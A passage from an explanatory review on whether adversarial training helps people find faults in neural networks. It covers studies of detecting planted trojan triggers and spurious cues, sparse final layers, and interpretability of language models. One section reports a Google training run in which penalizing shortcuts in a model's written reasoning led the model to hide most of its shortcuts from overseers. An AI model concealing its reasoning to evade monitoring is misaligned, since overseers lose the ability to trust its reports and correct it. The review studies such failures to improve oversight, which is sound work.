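| Natural object in the photograph | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 points, so a test set would not have revealed the problem.

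Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. This gave the methods an unrealistic advantage, because an overseer looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't know what to put in the images. They measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's location, and most methods did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all.

They then tested nine methods that synthesize images likely to make the network answer wrongly, hoping the images would look like the trigger. A thousand people took part, in groups of 100 that each saw the output of one method or of all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none generally worked when the trigger was a change of style. People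 who saw the output of all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Some of the best methods came from research on attacks. For example, "robust feature-level adversaries" use an image generator to create patches that fool the network in many different photographs. ("Robust" describes the patches, not the network.) This work supports the idea that attacks can serve as interpretability tools, but it doesn't test the fifth premise, because the network attacked, a ResNet-50, had ordinary training.

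Adversarial training might help with one weakness of these methods. Casper and colleagues note that a synthesized patch may look like a fork but fool the network through a hidden pattern unrelated to forks. A robust network responds less to faint patterns, so what a person sees in the patch is more likely to be what fools it.

But adversarial training puts little pressure on a network to unlearn a trojan. If the training data contain images with the trigger, the trigger predicts the label in those images and small changes can't easily remove it, so it can be a robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. Casper and colleagues' patches covered 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 color values. Changing each value by a quarter of the brightness range gives an $\ell_2$ change of $0.25\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or about 28, which is more than nine times a common limit of 3 in adversarial training. A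 network trained against changes of size 3 could therefore still respond to the patch.

Planting the same 12 trojans in a standard and a robust ResNet-50 and repeating the surveys would directly test whether robustness makes trojans easier to find. A positive result might not extend to accidental faults because, as Casper and colleagues point out, networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary bugs.

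### People looking for bad cues

Accidental faults often come from relying on cues that happened to predict the label in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. They added a text tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a false cue. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class.

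When an image contained the tag, gradient maps of the faulty networks marked it, but maps of sound networks often did too. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a map that marks only the tag, gradient maps for the dog networks scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A reviewer could therefore reject a sound network because its map highlighted a tag the network didn't rely on.

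Adversarial training might reduce these false alarms. On BlockMNIST, standard networks' gradients highlighted a patch that the networks didn't use, but robust networks' gradients left it out. A hospital tag on an X-ray is a similar case, but Adebayo and colleagues used ordinary training, so their results don't show whether adversarial training would help there.

In one user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. They saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the network's answer, scores for how much the answer depended on named concepts, or no explanation. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues.

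Without a warning, the median rating for faulty networks was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the networks. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for people who saw concept scores and stayed at 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad maps or training images. People can use concept scores to confirm a suspected cue but not to discover a new one, because someone has to name the cue in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods differently, however, and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown false cues.

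*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) gave people explanations of a robust network. The network, an ImageNet ResNet-50, computes 2,048 features, and its final layer gives each feature a separate weight for each class. Wong and colleagues replaced this layer with a sparse one that used only a few dozen features per class. They then showed people synthesized pictures of five features, with their weights for one class, and asked which of three photographs the network would most strongly assign to that class. People didn't know what the class was, and guessing would be right 33% of the time.

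People predicted the network correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer, but only 36% with the dense layer. Both versions used the same adversarially trained network, which Wong and colleagues had chosen because its features produce clearer pictures. Clear pictures alone hardly helped people predict the network. It also had to base its decisions on few enough features.

The study also found that, with a sparse final layer, 26% of the robust network's mistakes could each be corrected by setting a single feature to zero. Wong and colleagues showed people some of these misclassified photographs, along with pictures of the features but without any class names. People said that the feature behind the mistake matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. This is the best evidence here that people can recognize why a robust network went wrong, although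 a computer had already picked out the responsible feature.

None of these studies compared people's ability to find faults in robust and standard networks. Wong and colleagues compared final layers, and Casper and Adebayo and their colleagues compared explanation methods. Bhusal and colleagues did compare robust with standard networks, but they only asked students how much the maps made them trust the network.

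Wong and colleagues' measurements without people do allow a comparison. They limited each ImageNet network to the ten features with the largest weights for each class:

| Network | Final layer | Accuracy with all features (%) | Accuracy with ten features per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dense | 74.03 | 58.46 |
| Robust | Dense | 61.23 | 28.99 |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 |
| Robust | Sparse | 59.99 | 45.82 |

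With a sparse layer, ten features preserved 97% of the standard network's accuracy but only 76% of the robust network's. The robust network's features may be easier to recognize individually, but a reviewer has to inspect more of them to account for its decisions. On a task with ten scene classes, ten features preserved nearly all of both networks' accuracy, so the robust network's disadvantage may matter mainly when there are many classes.

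### Language models

Adversarial training made a nearly complete circuit for one behavior easier to isolate in GPT-2 Small, but Elimadi did not test whether people could use that circuit to find a fault. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that before people can use an explanation for debugging, it must make a claim that an experiment could prove wrong, and the claim must hold on new inputs.

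Lee and colleagues argue that SAE features are often flawed. Changing one feature can alter several behaviors, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Sometimes several features seem to cause the same behavior, with no principled way to choose between them. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in a model's activations on chat conversations. The feature did not generalize to ordinary web text.

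Adversarial training might make features more consistent across similar inputs, since it penalizes large reactions to small changes in the embeddings. It would help less with another problem that Lee and colleagues describe. Suppose a translation model must choose a grammatical gender for "doctor", and every doctor in its training data is a man. An internal unit that leads to the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men. The model is biased if the unit responds to doctors, but may be working properly if it responds to men. An overseer can't separate the two concepts using the training data, and a small change to an embedding is unlikely to turn one into the other. Whether or not the model is robust, the overseer needs sentences in which only one of them applies, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

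Some faults appear only on inputs that nobody has thought to test. Räuker and colleagues describe relaxed adversarial training, in which the trainer looks for internal activations that would make the model fail, instead of a complete input. For example, a trainer who can't find a prompt that makes a model leak a password might still find activations that do, and train the model to behave properly under them. Interpretability tools can guide the search, in which case they help make the model robust, rather than robustness making the model easier to interpret.

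With this method, a trainer who chooses activations that no text could produce may make the model robust to states that never occur and leave it vulnerable to a prompt that someone can type. Training on internal activations can also change the signals that an overseer monitors. In one experiment discussed earlier, penalizing the direction that carried an unwanted feature led the network to rebuild the feature in other directions. An overseer would need to recheck their monitors after any training of this kind.

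### Pressure on what the overseer reads

Standard adversarial training rewards a network for answering correctly on altered inputs and gives it no reward for a reassuring explanation. If a loss instead penalizes signs of a fault in what the overseer reads, the network can lower that loss by hiding them.

A training accident at Google shows the difference. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer may notice when a model takes a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning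 would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cited the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The case is not evidence that robustness makes models hide their reasons, because a penalty on written reasoning is not adversarial training. The penalty is closer to methods that train attribution maps to match human annotations. With those methods, Dembinsky and colleagues saw the maps improve more than the networks' reliance on the right evidence.

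In an image classifier, it is easy to separate what is trained from what the overseer inspects, because the label is the model's output and the overseer computes the gradient map afterward. This is harder in a language model, whose written reasoning is part of its output. If a developer trains the model on adversarial prompts, applies the loss to everything it writes, and penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out. To get both robustness and readable reasoning, the developer would have to apply the loss only to the final answer or action. Even that might affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.

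### What robust training costs

In Wong and colleagues' 2021 study, the ImageNet network made about 260 errors per 1,000 photographs after ordinary training and 388 after adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points between standard and robust networks.

We can work out how much easier the errors would have to be to catch. Let $e$ be a network's error rate and $c$ the share of its errors that the overseer catches. The robust network leaves fewer uncaught errors if

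$$(1-c_{\text{robust}})\,e_{\text{robust}} < (1-c_{\text{standard}})\,e_{\text{standard}}$$

At Wong and colleagues' error rates, an overseer who catches 40% of the standard network's errors would have to catch about 60% of the robust network's to leave the same number uncaught. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A robust network could still be the better choice if a rare but dangerous fault were much easier to find in it.

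The trade-off is better when networks are trained with a small perturbation budget. Aggarwal and colleagues' smallest budget gave recognizable gradients with almost no loss of accuracy. A small budget might also avoid some of the extra reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues found mostly grew with the budget.

Adversarial training also takes more computing. Ordinary training needs one gradient calculation per batch, to update the weights, and an attack with $k$ steps adds $k$ more to alter the inputs. Wong and colleagues' three-step attack therefore takes roughly four times as much computing per batch, and the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes about eight times as much. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 models needed about twelve gradient calculations per batch: ten for the attack, one for the altered text and one for the original. These are estimates,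 since gradients for the inputs alone take somewhat less computing than those for the weights.

Developers can reduce the total computing needed by adding adversarial training to an already trained network, as Elimadi did and as Croce and colleagues did. Training against one-step attacks takes even less computing, but the resulting model may have little protection against stronger attacks, as Elimadi's early trial showed. Räuker and colleagues worry more generally that developers won't adopt interpretable methods that reduce performance or need much more computing.

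Adversarial training makes a network resist only a narrow range of changes. On images it covers small changes to pixel values, and Elimadi's version covers small shifts in word embeddings. A new background, an unusual camera angle or a reworded request can be a much larger change. In Moayeri and colleagues' tests, robustness to small changes didn't carry over even to ordinary noise and blur. Accuracy on noisy and blurred images was roughly proportional to accuracy on clean photographs, so the robust networks, which were less accurate on clean photographs, usually made more mistakes on the noisy and blurred ones too.
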